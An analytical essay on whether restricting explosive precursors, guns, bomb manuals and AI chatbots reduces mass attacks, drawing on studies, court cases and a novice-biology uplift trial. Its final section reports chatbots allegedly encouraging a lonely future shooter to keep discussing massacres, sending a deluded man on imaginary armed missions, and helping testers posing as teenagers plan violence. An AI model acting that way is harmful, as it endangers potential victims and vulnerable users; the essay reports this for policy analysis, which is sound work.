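Homemade explosives pose a different problem because their ingredients have ordinary uses in farming, cleaning and industry. The European Union's rules, which first applied in 2014 and became stricter in 2021, divide these chemicals, known as precursors, into two groups. Shops may not sell chemicals in the more dangerous group to the public above set concentrations, although some countries issue licences to buy some of them. Anyone may buy those in the second group. Sellers must report suspicious purchases, large losses and thefts of chemicals in either group, and since 2021 they have had 24 hours to do so. The 2021 rules also require sellers to check that business customers are genuine, and cover online marketplaces.

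The rules can therefore stop a plot by leading sellers to refuse a sale or alert the police. Alerting the police could matter more. If a plot needs five purchases, raising the chance that each one leads to a report from 5% to 20% would cut the plot's chance of staying hidden from 77% to 33%, even if no seller refused a sale. Screening orders for synthetic DNA works on a similar principle.

The evidence that the rules prevent attacks is thin. When the European Commission proposed the stricter version in 2018, it concluded in its evaluation that the original rules had reduced the supply to the public and increased reports of suspicious purchases, but that countries applied them unevenly. Neither result measures how many attacks were prevented, and the groups that attacked Paris in November 2015 and Brussels in March 2016 used homemade explosives after the rules took effect. Those were experienced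 networks, however, and an amateur acting alone may be easier to stop.

In 2018 the US National Academies published *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks by Restricting Access to Explosive Precursor Chemicals*. The committee traced the chemicals through their supply chains and identified retail sales, including online ones, as a weak point. It compared options ranging from voluntary measures by shops to a ban on sales to the public, but relied mainly on judgement because it had too little data to estimate how many attacks each would prevent. It recommended more support for voluntary measures and a fuller analysis before any new mandatory controls.

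Bomb-making also requires skill, so a plotter who gives up because he can't buy an ingredient might have failed later anyway. Precursor controls therefore prevent fewer attacks than the number of people they stop from buying ingredients would suggest.

### Metal detectors and displacement

In January 1973 American airports began to screen every passenger. Hijackings of American aircraft fell from more than two a month to almost none. The economist William Landes estimated that without screening there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings from 1973 to 1976 than the 11 that happened, which would be a reduction of 79% to 86%. Part of that reduction probably came from an agreement the United States and Cuba made in February 1973 to prosecute or return hijackers, since Cuba had been the most common destination.

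In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), Walter Enders and Todd Sandler tracked several kinds of international terrorist attack each quarter from 1968 to 1988 and tested whether the others changed when one became harder. Metal detectors reduced hijackings, but assassinations increased, as did other kinds of hostage-taking. Stronger embassy security similarly led to fewer attacks on the buildings but more assassinations of officials elsewhere.

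The substitutes were not clearly less deadly than hijacking. Most hijackers of the period wanted a ransom, a political concession or a free flight, and most hijackings ended without any deaths, whereas a successful assassination kills someone. But neither substitute put a whole planeload of people at risk. Because the study doesn't track individual attackers, it also can't show whether the same groups switched or different groups with other aims became more active in the same years.

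Whether displacement cancels the benefit of a restriction depends on the share of blocked attackers who switch methods, *q*, and the deaths per substitute attack as a fraction of the deaths per original attack, *k*. For each death prevented by blocking the original attacks, the substitute attacks cause *q* × *k* deaths. Suppose a law blocks 40 of 100 shootings that would each have killed eight people, and 30 of the 40 attackers switch to a method that kills four. The number of attacks falls by only 10%, from 100 to 90, but deaths fall by 25%, from 800 to 600. Even if all 40 switched, there would be 160 fewer deaths than without the law.

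The law could do harm if attackers switched to a deadlier weapon. In the older terrorism data, *k* would be about 0.5 for a switch from guns to knives and about 4 for a switch from guns to fire or explosives. However, a would-be gunman might not be as deadly with a bomb as the groups in that data were.

Two school attacks on the same day illustrate how fewer people may die when an attacker has a less deadly weapon. On 14 December 2012, a man with a knife wounded 23 children and a woman at a school in Chenpeng, China, and nobody died. Hours later, a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. One pair of cases can't establish an average, and people with knives have killed many children in other attacks. The difference could also come from the attackers' intentions.

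Klein's *Beyond Intent* describes a study of American school shootings that accounted for the shooter's motive and background. Intent to kill mattered, but victims were also more likely to die when the shooter used a more powerful gun. So fewer people probably die when an equally determined attacker has a weaker weapon, though a determined attacker may also choose a more powerful gun for reasons the researchers couldn't measure.

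### Homemade guns in Halle

On Yom Kippur in October 2019, Stephan Balliet tried to enter a synagogue in Halle, Germany, where about 50 people were praying. He had made most of his weapons himself, partly to show that homemade guns could work. The synagogue's locked door kept him out. He shot and killed a woman in the street outside and a man in a nearby kebab shop. His guns jammed repeatedly, and several people he aimed at got away.

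Balliet admired the Christchurch gunman, who had killed 51 people with factory-made rifles seven months earlier. Access to instructions helped Balliet get around Germany's gun laws, but his homemade guns were much less reliable than guns from a shop, and they jammed during the attack. The laws therefore seem to have reduced the deaths without preventing the attack. However, the locked synagogue door probably saved more people than the jams did, since most of the intended victims were behind it, and the guns still worked well enough to kill two people.

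### What suicide can teach about restricting means

The best evidence that removing a method can stop people comes from suicide in Britain. Until the 1960s, household gas contained carbon monoxide, and gas poisoning was the most common method of suicide. Suppliers then gradually switched to gas without carbon monoxide, for commercial reasons. According to the criminologists Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew, suicides by gas in England and Wales fell from 2,368 in 1963 to 23 in 1975, and total suicides fell from 5,714 to 3,693.

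Deaths by other methods rose by 324, so if they would otherwise have stayed level, switching methods offset only about 14% of the fall. Better medical care and other social changes may have contributed to the fall. Some people may have switched to less lethal methods and survived, in which case deaths fell more than attempts did. But many people who would have killed themselves with gas evidently didn't die by suicide.

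Suicidal crises often pass, and most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide, so delaying an attempt can save a life. RAND reports that household gun ownership is associated with 60% of the variation in suicide rates between American states, although this correlation doesn't establish a cause.

The comparison with suicide is stronger because many mass attackers are themselves suicidal or in crisis, and some get their gun less than a month before the attack. A waiting period or a permit interview might have delayed some of them until the crisis passed.

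Other differences weaken the comparison with suicide. Few attackers act on impulse, and some plan for years. Many want to harm particular people, and that wish may last longer than a suicidal crisis. An attacker who gives up on one method can end up with a deadlier one, as Breivik did. The change in gas supplies reached every home and required nothing from the people at risk, whereas a new law on gun sales wouldn't affect the several hundred million guns Americans already own. Researchers can follow up survivors of suicide attempts, but they can't identify the people whom a restriction deterred from a mass attack.

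### The number of attacks and the deaths per attack

The evidence suggests that gun licensing, and changes as large as Australia's, have some effect on the *number* of attacks. The American estimates are probably too high. A licensing law that prevented a quarter of public mass shootings would fit what is known about attackers better than one that prevented 60%. Guns are easy enough to get in the United States that access isn't what limits attacks there now, but a law could limit access for people who are barred from buying guns or whose crisis would pass before they could get one. Controls on bomb precursors probably stop some amateurs, but nobody has measured how many, and those people can still use a car or a knife.

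The case that restrictions reduce *deaths per attack* is somewhat stronger, because it only requires attackers to end up with worse weapons, as happened in Halle, and not to give up. Siegel's estimate of 38% fewer deaths under magazine bans is more believable than Klarevas's 97%, although its interval reaches down to 12%. The main danger is that attackers switch to something deadlier. Those most likely to do so are the patient and capable attackers who already cause a disproportionate share of the deaths.

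## Whether access to instructions changes what attackers do

Instructions like those the Halle gunman used can have four effects, each on a different term in the chain from population to deaths. They can enable an attack by someone who couldn't otherwise have managed one, which raises *s*, the share of would-be attackers with the skill. They can make an attack deadlier, which raises *d*. They can lead a reader to decide on a method he had not considered, which raises *i*. They can also help the police detect the reader, because searching for a manual or asking strangers about it leaves traces. That lowers *u*, the share of attackers whom nobody stops, so access to instructions could in principle prevent some attacks.

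### Bomb manuals before the web

American politicians were already worried about online bomb manuals when few people used the internet. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Congress asked the Attorney General to find out how much instructional material was available and whether terrorists used it. The US Department of Justice (1997) reported that anyone who wanted detailed instructions could easily get them. The Library of Congress held at least 50 publications largely about making bombs and similar weapons, and a single website offered more than 110 texts. Some of the most useful sources were legitimate manuals for soldiers, farmers and engineers.

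The Department had much less evidence that the material had made a difference. Between 1985 and June 1996, investigators of at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings recovered literature that the suspects had obtained from the internet. The FBI counted 9,751 bombings from 1990 to 1995 alone, according to figures reproduced by the National Academies. Even if all 30 bombings took place in those six years, they would be about 0.3% of the total. The true share is probably higher, because 30 is a minimum and excludes bombings by people who learned from printed manuals.

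Bombings in the United States rose almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994, but the Department said it had no data on how much of the rise, if any, came from easier access to instructions. The timing suggests that the internet was not the main cause. The FBI's count of actual and attempted bombings, including firebombings, rose by 89% between 1990 and 1992, when hardly anyone was online, and fell by nearly a fifth in 1995, as internet use was spreading. Few of these incidents were mass attacks. The 3,163 recorded in 1994 killed 31 people in total.

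In a few cases, instructions clearly helped. A bombing suspect in Kansas admitted building his device from a description in a magazine article about a murder. Members of a tax protest group in Minnesota made ricin using a mail-order pamphlet, but the FBI arrested them while they were still deciding whom to poison.

For nuclear weapons, published information seems to have helped only hoaxers. The Department knew of about 117 threats to set off a nuclear device since 1970. Roughly half included sketches or details taken from public sources, including thrillers. As far as the Department knew, nobody had built a working nuclear weapon from published instructions.

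### Whether reading can replace practice

In *Beyond the Internet* (2010), the political scientist Michael Kenney challenged the common view that terrorists could train online without a camp or practical experience. He distinguished *techne*, the abstract technical knowledge that a manual can teach, from *mētis*, which is close to tacit knowledge.

Many manuals also contain errors. Conway, Parker and Looney, who analysed 26 issues of jihadist magazines, note that sceptics often point to mistakes in online bomb-making instructions. Stenersen (2008), *The Internet A Virtual Training Camp*, examined whether al-Qaeda was making an organised effort to train its followers online. Conway and colleagues report that the poor quality of the material led Stenersen to compare the internet to a "pre-school of jihad" rather than a university.

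In *Bomb-Making for Beginners*, Stenersen later studied online explosives courses run by al-Qaeda sympathisers. A course can do more than a manual because a teacher can answer questions and correct mistakes. She found that the courses attracted a lot of interest but few active participants, much as many people sympathise with terrorists but few attack. Fear of detection may have kept people from taking part, because students had to write to strangers who could be police officers.

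A patient beginner can sometimes learn enough from reading to succeed without a teacher, and Kenney's argument doesn't show otherwise. Breivik had no formal training in explosives and relied heavily on material he found online, yet his car bomb worked. He also had savings and weeks to work on it. Practice probably improves the odds a great deal, but in-person training doesn't guarantee success. Faisal Shahzad, who tried to bomb Times Square in New York in 2010, had trained with militants in Pakistan, and his car bomb failed.

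### Who learns online

The most detailed figures on how terrorists use instructions come from *Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers* (Gill, Corner and colleagues, 2017), which covers 223 people convicted of terrorism in the United Kingdom since 1990 or who died while carrying out an attack there. Of these, 54% had learned something online about what they intended to do. The share rose to 76% from 2012 onwards, but the number of offenders each year did not rise substantially. This is weak evidence that easier access to instructions was not creating many new terrorists, though better policing could have hidden an increase.

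About a third (32%) of the people in the study used online resources to prepare for an attack, and 9% chose a target after researching it online. Only one in ten used the internet to overcome a specific obstacle while planning an attack, which is the closest the study comes to measuring whether instructions made an attack possible. Even that help didn't always work. Two men who had researched bomb-making online left car bombs in London in June 2007, but neither bomb went off. The men then drove a vehicle into a terminal at Glasgow Airport, and the only person who died was one of the attackers.

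People were more likely to have learned online if their plots were difficult or they had no accomplices.

| Offenders | Compared with | Odds ratio for learning online |
|---|---|---|
| Planned to attack a government target | Planned to attack civilians | 4.50 |
| Met other extremists in person | Did not | 4.39 |
| Extreme right-wing | Jihadist | 3.39 |
| Planned to use a homemade bomb | Planned another kind of attack | 3.34 |
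| Acted alone | Belonged to a cell | 2.64 |

Gill and colleagues describe these figures as "times more likely", which exaggerates the differences. An odds ratio compares the odds of learning online with the odds of not doing so, and it is much larger than the ratio of the two shares when a behaviour is common. Of those who planned to attack a government target, 83% had learned online. An odds ratio of 4.50 means that the odds in the comparison group were:

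**(0.83 / 0.17) / 4.50 ≈ 1.08**

Those odds correspond to a share of about 52%, so people who chose government targets were about 1.6 times as likely to have learned online, not 4.5 times.

The study's summary also contradicts its detailed results and discussion, which both link online learning to people who acted alone. The summary states that members of a cell were more likely to learn online, which is probably a mistake. Gill and colleagues suggest that people who act alone have to look elsewhere for what cell members can learn from each other. However, people who learned online were also more likely to have met other extremists and, among those who planned attacks, to have attended training camps, so the internet didn't simply replace personal contact.

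The sample may overstate how common online learning is among terrorists. Owning a terrorist manual can be a crime in Britain, so some people are in the data because they downloaded one. Half of the convictions were for activities such as fundraising or spreading propaganda, and only 14% were related to a completed attack. But Gill and colleagues relied mainly on press reports and had to count "unknown" as "no", which would make online learning look rarer. Journalists probably write more about a bomb-maker's computer than about a knife attacker's, and that alone could produce some of the differences in the table.

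The internet can also supply a motive or an idea without teaching any skill. About 14% of the offenders decided on violence after seeing something online. One of them, Roshonara Choudhry, needed no instructions to stab a Member of Parliament in 2010, but she did so after a video convinced her that women too had a duty to fight.

### Whether people who learn online do better

Studies differ on whether attackers who learn online are more successful. Gill and colleagues found that people in Britain who had carried out a lethal attack were more likely to have learned online. But an earlier study by Gill and Corner of lone-actor terrorists in the United States and Europe found that those who learned online were significantly less likely to kill or injure anyone. *The Online Behaviors of Islamic State Terrorists in the United States* describes that result and covers 231 people who acted for Islamic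 State between 2012 and 2019. It concludes that using the internet may have made them less likely to succeed. Unlike the British study, it found that online activity was similar for simple and sophisticated attacks.

One possible reason is that online activity gives investigators evidence they can use to detect plots. Another is that people choose whether to look for instructions, and those who need them often have the hardest plans. A beginner who wants to build a bomb almost certainly needs a manual, but a gunman may not. In the invented example below, 60% of gunmen and 20% of bombers kill somebody, and learning online makes no difference to either group.

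| Attackers | Learned online | Did not learn online |
|---|---|---|
| Gunmen | 12 of 20 killed someone | 48 of 80 killed someone |
| Bombers | 16 of 80 killed someone | 4 of 20 killed someone |
| All | 28 of 100 (28%) | 52 of 100 (52%) |

People who learned online appear about half as likely to kill, although what they learned had no effect. A fair comparison would therefore need to be between people with similar skills attempting the same kind of attack. The gap in the real studies could come from detection, the choice of method, or both.

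Whether exposure outweighs the help depends on how much the instructions improve an attacker's chances. Suppose that a would-be attacker succeeds with probability *a* without instructions and *b* with them. The extra risk of detection cancels the benefit when the share of readers who are caught because they sought instructions is:

**h = 1 − a/b**

If a manual raises the chance of success from 40% to 50%, the police need to catch only 20% of its readers to cancel the benefit. If it raises the chance from 1% to 10%, they need to catch 90%. Detection could easily offset the modest help that a manual gives with a simple attack, but it is much less likely to offset instructions that make a complex attack feasible for beginners.

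### *Inspire* magazine

*Inspire* is the best-known attempt to train attackers through a publication. Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen launched the English-language magazine in 2010, with considerable editorial input from two Americans, Samir Khan and Anwar al-Awlaki. It was mostly propaganda, but one section gave practical instructions to readers who could not travel to a training camp.

Nobody appears to have published a reliable count of how many plots followed *Inspire*'s instructions or how many of those produced a working device. START's *New study evaluates English language jihadist magazine* links the magazine to several plots in the United States, including the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, which killed three people. The two brothers responsible had the magazine, but prosecutors argued in a court filing that the brothers would have struggled to make such bombs without training or help.

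Other attackers who read the magazine were less successful. One of the couple who shot 14 people dead in San Bernardino, California, in 2015 had studied its bomb-making instructions, but the bomb they left at the scene never went off. These are famous cases, so we can't estimate a success rate from them.

*Inspire* may have had more influence by suggesting methods than by teaching skills. In *From Inspire to Rumiyah*, Zekulin tested whether methods promoted in *Inspire* and the Islamic State magazine *Rumiyah* later appeared in 166 jihadist plots and attacks by residents of 14 Western democracies. Some did, but often long after publication, and Zekulin concluded that readers had not taken up the advice as it was published.

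The delay makes it unlikely that the magazines caused a sudden wave of copycats. They could still have had a slower effect, because old issues remained in circulation and a plotter could read one years later. Even when attackers use a method soon after a magazine publishes it, the magazine may not have influenced them. The editors could have noticed that the method was already becoming popular, or the attackers could have got the idea from news coverage of an earlier attack.

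### What finding a manual proves

In many of the cases that the Justice Department described, investigators found a manual in the home of someone who had built or planned to build a bomb. The Department considered this "strong circumstantial evidence" that the person had used the manual. But that doesn't show that the manual helped, because the bomber might have learned the same things elsewhere without it, or it might have made his device worse. Owning a popular magazine is especially weak evidence that it helped. If 60% of all jihadist plotters own *Inspire*, about 60% of jihadist bombers will own it even if it taught none of them anything.

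A British case shows how hard it is to establish what a manual contributed. *A critical analysis of the role of the internet* (Holbrook, 2015) uses court documents to reconstruct a plot by two men preparing to attack Jewish targets. For reasons unrelated to terrorism, police visited an address that one of them used and found signs of an attempt to make explosives. The men had *Inspire* and a huge collection of other manuals, some from government agencies. Yet they never produced a working device and were still searching online for answers to basic questions.

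The order of events complicates the prosecution's case that *Inspire* guided the men. They began experimenting about three weeks before their arrest but obtained the issue found on their laptop only a few days before it, so that issue can't have prompted the first experiments. Detectives suspected that the men had also used an earlier issue. The men had been scouting possible targets for months before they downloaded a document that recommended doing so. The same document advised anyone arrested in the West to stay silent. One of the men ignored every question the police asked, but he could have decided to do that on his own.

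Holbrook concludes that the difficulty of applying online material greatly reduced the threat the men posed. He avoids generalising from one case. The men might also have become more capable if the police had not arrested them.

### The comparison nobody has made

To show that instructions caused an outcome, researchers must estimate what would have happened without them. They could compare similar plots before and after a manual appeared, and check whether the same change occurred among people unlikely to read it. For *Inspire*, that might mean comparing jihadists in English-speaking countries with other extremists in the same countries. They would need to count failed devices and foiled plots as well as deaths.

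Zekulin's study comes closest to showing whether access to instructions changes what attackers do, because it checks the order of events in a large set of plots. But it measures when methods first appeared, not whether instructions made attackers more successful, and the dates alone can't show what would have happened without the magazines.

As with gun laws, there are so few cases that even a well-designed study could fail to detect a large effect. Benda and Doctor's American data include about 22 bombers who attempted attacks over 16 years, about 45% of whom failed. If a new manual halved the failure rate, researchers would need about 32 attempts before its publication and 32 afterwards to have even a 50% chance of detecting the change. At the American rate, collecting that many cases would take more than 45 years.

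Removing manuals could provide a similar test. Social media companies cracked down on terrorist accounts around 2016, for example, but no study appears to have measured whether later attackers became less competent as a result. Islamic State was also losing territory at the time, which could have affected both the number of plots and the help that plotters received.

### Laws on instructional material

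American law mainly targets people who provide instructions. Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ban on distributing bomb-making information for criminal purposes in 1995. Congress postponed it, partly because of free-speech concerns, but passed a version after the Justice Department supported one in a report. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online*, the law covers anyone who teaches or distributes information on making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction, if they intend it to be used in a federal crime of violence or know that a particular recipient intends to use it that way.

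Merely owning a manual is therefore not a crime under this law, and neither is publishing one without such intent or knowledge. A broader ban would be hard to defend under the US Constitution. But prosecutors don't have to wait for an attack. In 2020 Jarrett William Smith, a US soldier, pleaded guilty after giving bomb-making instructions to an undercover FBI agent.

British law goes much further. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect or possess, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the person was planning an attack. A 2019 law extended the offence to viewing such material online and raised the maximum sentence from 10 to 15 years. A 2006 law punishes people who spread terrorist publications, even if they are only reckless about whether doing so will encourage or help an attacker.

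These laws could prevent attacks by denying people information or by allowing the police to arrest them early. The first explanation is less convincing. In 1997 the Justice Department found that many useful instructions came from lawful manuals, and the two men in Holbrook's case used government publications and videos by science enthusiasts. A ban on terrorist publications would not have removed any of these sources, though it might still stop some people who are too lazy or frightened to look further.

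Early arrest is more plausible, especially in Britain, where the police can arrest someone for having a manual before they can prove that he has chosen a target. How many attacks this prevents depends on what proportion of those people would have gone on to attack, which nobody knows. If it were one in 100, then 100 convictions would prevent at most one attack, and the other 99 people would go to prison even though they would never have attacked.

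The two aims can also conflict. *The Online Behaviors of Islamic State Terrorists* warns that removing content may hamper investigations and inadvertently help terrorists. Police may find a plotter by monitoring a website, but taking it down may push him somewhere they can't see. The effect of removing a site depends on whether it teaches anything useful and how closely the police are watching it.

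No published evaluation appears to show whether either country's law has reduced the number of attacks. The foiled share of jihadist plots is 74% in Britain and about 75% in the United States, although only Britain punishes simple possession. This doesn't show that the British law is useless, because American police rely heavily on informants and undercover agents, who may achieve the same result. An evaluation would need to establish how many people convicted only of possessing instructions had begun to prepare an attack, but British courts can convict them without deciding that.

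## What AI chatbots have added in real plots and in trials

Unlike a manual, a chatbot can answer follow-up questions, suggest what went wrong and adapt its advice to what the user has already tried. That makes it more like the online instructors whom few al-Qaeda sympathisers dared to contact. It can also refuse, give wrong answers, or leave a record with a company that might call the police.

The effect of chatbots on the number of attacks depends on uplift, which is how much better a person performs with an AI tool added to the resources they already had. For nearly everyone, those resources include a search engine. Evidence from real plots shows what attackers asked chatbots, but not how they would have done without them. Trials compare how people perform with and without chatbots, but the participants are volunteers who have no wish to hurt anyone.

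### Plots that involved a chatbot

*“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (Renard, Cook and Vlagyimirova, 2026), published by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, examines plots in which people used AI to prepare violence. It sets aside the many extremists who use AI for propaganda. ICCT has identified "at least eleven" such plots in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025, but it analyses twelve. Twelve is consistent with that minimum and is the better count of the cases examined. The opening example is a teenager arrested in Montreal in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police allege that he used AI in the potential planning, but they have released few details.

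Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works with technology companies, has made a wider count. It found 30 cases in which someone used AI, with more than 70 deaths in total, according to The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026). One of the deadliest was a car bomb near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025, which killed at least a dozen people. Tech Against Terrorism says the engineer in the group behind it had researched explosives with ChatGPT and YouTube. Some or all of the attacks in the count might have happened without AI.

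### Las Vegas and Palm Springs

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US special forces soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, and the vehicle exploded. Seven people had minor injuries. He wrote that the explosion was a wake-up call, not a terrorist attack, so he may not have been trying to kill anyone else.

Las Vegas police said that the soldier had used ChatGPT while preparing. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT's answers contained warnings and information already available on the internet. The company has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, and a search engine would probably have served him about as well. With his training, he probably also needed less help than most people. There is no public evidence that the chatbot gave him a motive or helped him obtain anything. Nor did his use of it expose him, since police learned of the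 conversations only afterwards.

The Palm Springs bombing is a better candidate for a case in which a chatbot added to an attacker's skill. In May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic, killing himself and injuring four other people. A federal complaint against Daniel Park alleged that Bartkus had researched explosives with an AI chat program, that Park had supplied him with chemicals, and that the two had experimented together months earlier. Park died in custody before trial, so no court tested these claims.

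If the complaint is right, Bartkus got his materials from a person, and some of his skill may have come from practice. The chatbot could still have helped him, but no public evidence shows which answers he used or whether the bomb would have failed without them. Explosives manuals were easy to find long before chatbots, so a search engine could have supplied at least some of the same information, though perhaps more slowly. His hostility to human reproduction seems to have come from an online subculture, not the chatbot.

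### Florida State University

Prosecutors have charged Phoenix Ikner with murdering two people at Florida State University in April 2025, in a shooting that also injured six. He has pleaded not guilty. A reporter for the magazine Mother Jones read a year of his ChatGPT history, including more than 6,600 messages from him. In the three hours before the shooting, Ikner asked ChatGPT eight questions about firearms and 11 about mass shootings.

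His questions about guns were basic and concerned weapons he already had, so he could have found the answers with a search engine or in the manufacturer's instructions. One of the guns still failed during the attack. He also asked about the building he is accused of attacking, which he could have visited as a student.

The conversations' effect on his motivation is much harder to judge. A year before the shooting, he asked whether the Oklahoma City bombing was justified, and ChatGPT answered that such an attack never is. Over the following months he wrote dozens of times about loneliness, romantic failure and suicide. The chatbot responded with sympathy and suggested crisis lines, but it also discussed massacres with him in detail and encouraged him to keep chatting, neither of which a search engine can do. The logs don't show that the chatbot gave him the idea, since he was already asking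 about political violence a year earlier, and they can't show whether he would have gone through with the attack without it.

The case also suggests that chatbots could make detection harder, because someone who confides in a chatbot may feel less need to confide in a friend who might tip off the police. OpenAI says it found Ikner's account only after the attack, and it hasn't said whether its automated system had ever flagged him.

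### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a user who had been describing scenarios involving gun violence. According to Mother Jones, staff debated whether to tell the police, but the company's leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk and banned the account instead. Eight months later the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people at home and at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then died by suicide.

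OpenAI has confirmed the ban and the decision not to call the police. Malay Mail's *‘Happy shooting!’* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, adds that the family of a badly injured girl is suing the company over that decision. No court has ruled on the allegation that a referral would have prevented the attack. The ban did little, because Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept discussing violence there. OpenAI says it discovered that account only after the shooting.

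Too little of the conversations' content is public for anyone outside the investigation to say whether ChatGPT affected the attacker's motivation, skill or access to weapons, or whether a search engine would have done the same. The evidence is clearer on detection, because the conversations gave OpenAI a warning that a few web searches might not have given anyone, and OpenAI did not pass it on. Local police already knew about other worrying behaviour, so a referral would have added to an existing file.

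Attackers are so rare that nearly all the extra reports from a lower threshold would expose the private conversations of harmless people. The company says it has since improved its process for notifying the police.

Referrals could still matter a lot for simple attacks, because the chatbot adds so little skill. If a chatbot raised a gunman's chance of success from 80% to 84%, then by the formula used earlier for manuals, the police could cancel the gain by stopping only about 5% of the people who asked for such help.

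### Chatbots and the wish to attack

Several threat assessment specialists told Mother Jones that chatbots can speed up both violent thinking and planning. Andrea Ringrose, a specialist in Vancouver, described vulnerable people who look for validation and can now assemble a plan in minutes that they could not have put together themselves. A second specialist had seen troubling effects in about half a dozen recent cases, where technical answers made insecure people feel powerful. These accounts come from confidential files, and specialists in dangerous cases rarely see people whom a chatbot calmed down. Another source warned that single cases don't prove that the technology causes violence.

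A lawsuit filed in March 2026 makes the strongest allegation about motivation. It claims that Google's chatbot, Gemini, sent a deluded man in Florida on imaginary missions, and that during one of them he was armed and came close to carrying out a mass attack near Miami's airport. He later killed himself. Google said that its safeguards generally work well but that AI models aren't perfect. If the claim is true, the chatbot helped create the wish to attack in someone who might never have had it, which no manual or search engine could have done.

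### Boko Haram

The best evidence about organised groups comes from Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge. She held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, and its rival, Islamic State West Africa Province, according to Ingram's *The handler was the app*. One told her they had used AI "a lot". According to ADF Magazine, a US military publication about African security, Juelich found that the groups had specialised AI units and internal AI training, and that AI had helped them plan attacks and fix problems with weapons.

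These groups may gain more from a chatbot than a lone beginner does. They have weapons, experienced fighters and places to practise, so they can test an answer and ask again when it fails. Even so, when the Islamic State faction used AI to learn a motorcycle stunt from a film, 18 fighters died in training and eight managed it, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*.

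The interviews rely on the memories of former members, some of whom may exaggerate or play down what they did. They show that the groups used and valued chatbots, but without a comparison with similar groups that lacked AI, they can't show that the groups killed more people as a result. Some former members said their group had considered mass-casualty weapons, but Juelich describes its use of AI as conventional so far. She does warn that terrorists might seek AI's help with chemical and biological weapons.

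Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, reach a similar judgement about Islamic State. They think AI makes the worst cases more severe but only moderately worsens more likely ones, such as propaganda and planning. The group's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan told supporters in June 2025 that using AI was a religious duty, then retracted the claim. Its advice on how to use chatbots was shallow, and one suggestion was to ask for ideas for a modest-fashion business. However, Broekaert and Clarke point out that terrorists' early experiments with a technology often go badly before a breakthrough, so the group's use of AI may improve.

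### Why the cases give no rate

A plotter may use a chatbot only out of habit, as he does for homework and recipes. Ikner also used his for academic work, video games and sports. As chatbots spread, the share of attackers who use them will rise even if the answers never help any of them. Dividing the number of AI-assisted plots by time or population therefore doesn't give a rate of AI-caused attacks.

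The counts are also incomplete. ISD found 74 extremist attacks and plots in the United States in 2025, while ICCT's twelve cases come from two continents and nearly two years. Even if all twelve had been American plots from 2025, they would be only 16% of ISD's total. The two lists use different definitions, but far more than 16% of young adults use chatbots, and plotters are unlikely to avoid them. Investigators probably often don't check for chatbot use or don't announce it. When they do, the stored conversation makes the chatbot's role easy to see, while a conversation with a friend or research in a library leaves no such record.

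These cases leave out the people whom a chatbot stopped. Suppose that chatbots make five attacks possible and lead ten other plotters to give up, because of refusals, bad advice or a visit from the police. There would be five fewer attacks than without chatbots, but researchers would find five attackers with incriminating chat logs and few traces of the other ten. Chatbots could just as easily cause more attacks than they prevent, so we can't tell from these cases whether they increase or reduce attacks overall.

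Safety tests give some idea of how often chatbots refuse. Researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN posed as 13-year-old boys planning violence, and eight of ten chatbots helped them in more than half of their responses, according to Malay Mail. Google objected that the test used an old version of Gemini, and that its current model gives no "actionable" information beyond what a library or the open web contains. Tech Against Terrorism sent almost 2,500 requests to 27 models and judged about a third of the responses useful to a terrorist. (ICCT describes this as a third of the *models*, but The National makes clear that it was a third of the responses.)

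These tests show that refusals are unreliable. They don't show that the answers would help anyone succeed, since nobody tried to carry them out.

### Novices in a laboratory

The most informative trial tested whether chatbots could replace training in laboratory biology, where lack of skill seems to stop more people than it does in simple attacks. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading chatbots, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The core steps were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

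| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Grew cells, among regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 |
| Typical task, estimated by a statistical model | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

More than nine in ten participants in each group failed the core sequence. Only 6.6% succeeded without AI, so perfect instruction could have multiplied the number of successes by up to 15, and the chatbots came nowhere near that. The upper limit of 2.62 appears twice in the table by coincidence. The first is for completing the whole sequence, and the second is for a single typical task, which Hong and colleagues estimated after the trial by pooling results from all the tasks.

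There were signs of a modest benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks and were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. The result for growing cells was statistically significant among regular attenders (p = 0.025) but not quite significant among all participants (p = 0.059). Both tests were one-sided, meaning they looked only for improvement, so this evidence is a little weaker than the same p-values from two-sided tests would be.

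### What the trial can exclude

The trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 chatbots more than roughly tripled a complete beginner's chance of success at this kind of work, but it can't rule out a doubling or no benefit. Because so few people completed the sequence, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Small gains could also compound. If AI made success 1.42 times as likely at each of three independent steps, it would make success at all three about 2.9 times as likely, and a real weapon would take more than three steps. But AI can add less at steps where many people already succeed. Since 55% of people could grow cells without AI, help with that step could make success at it at most 1.8 times as likely.

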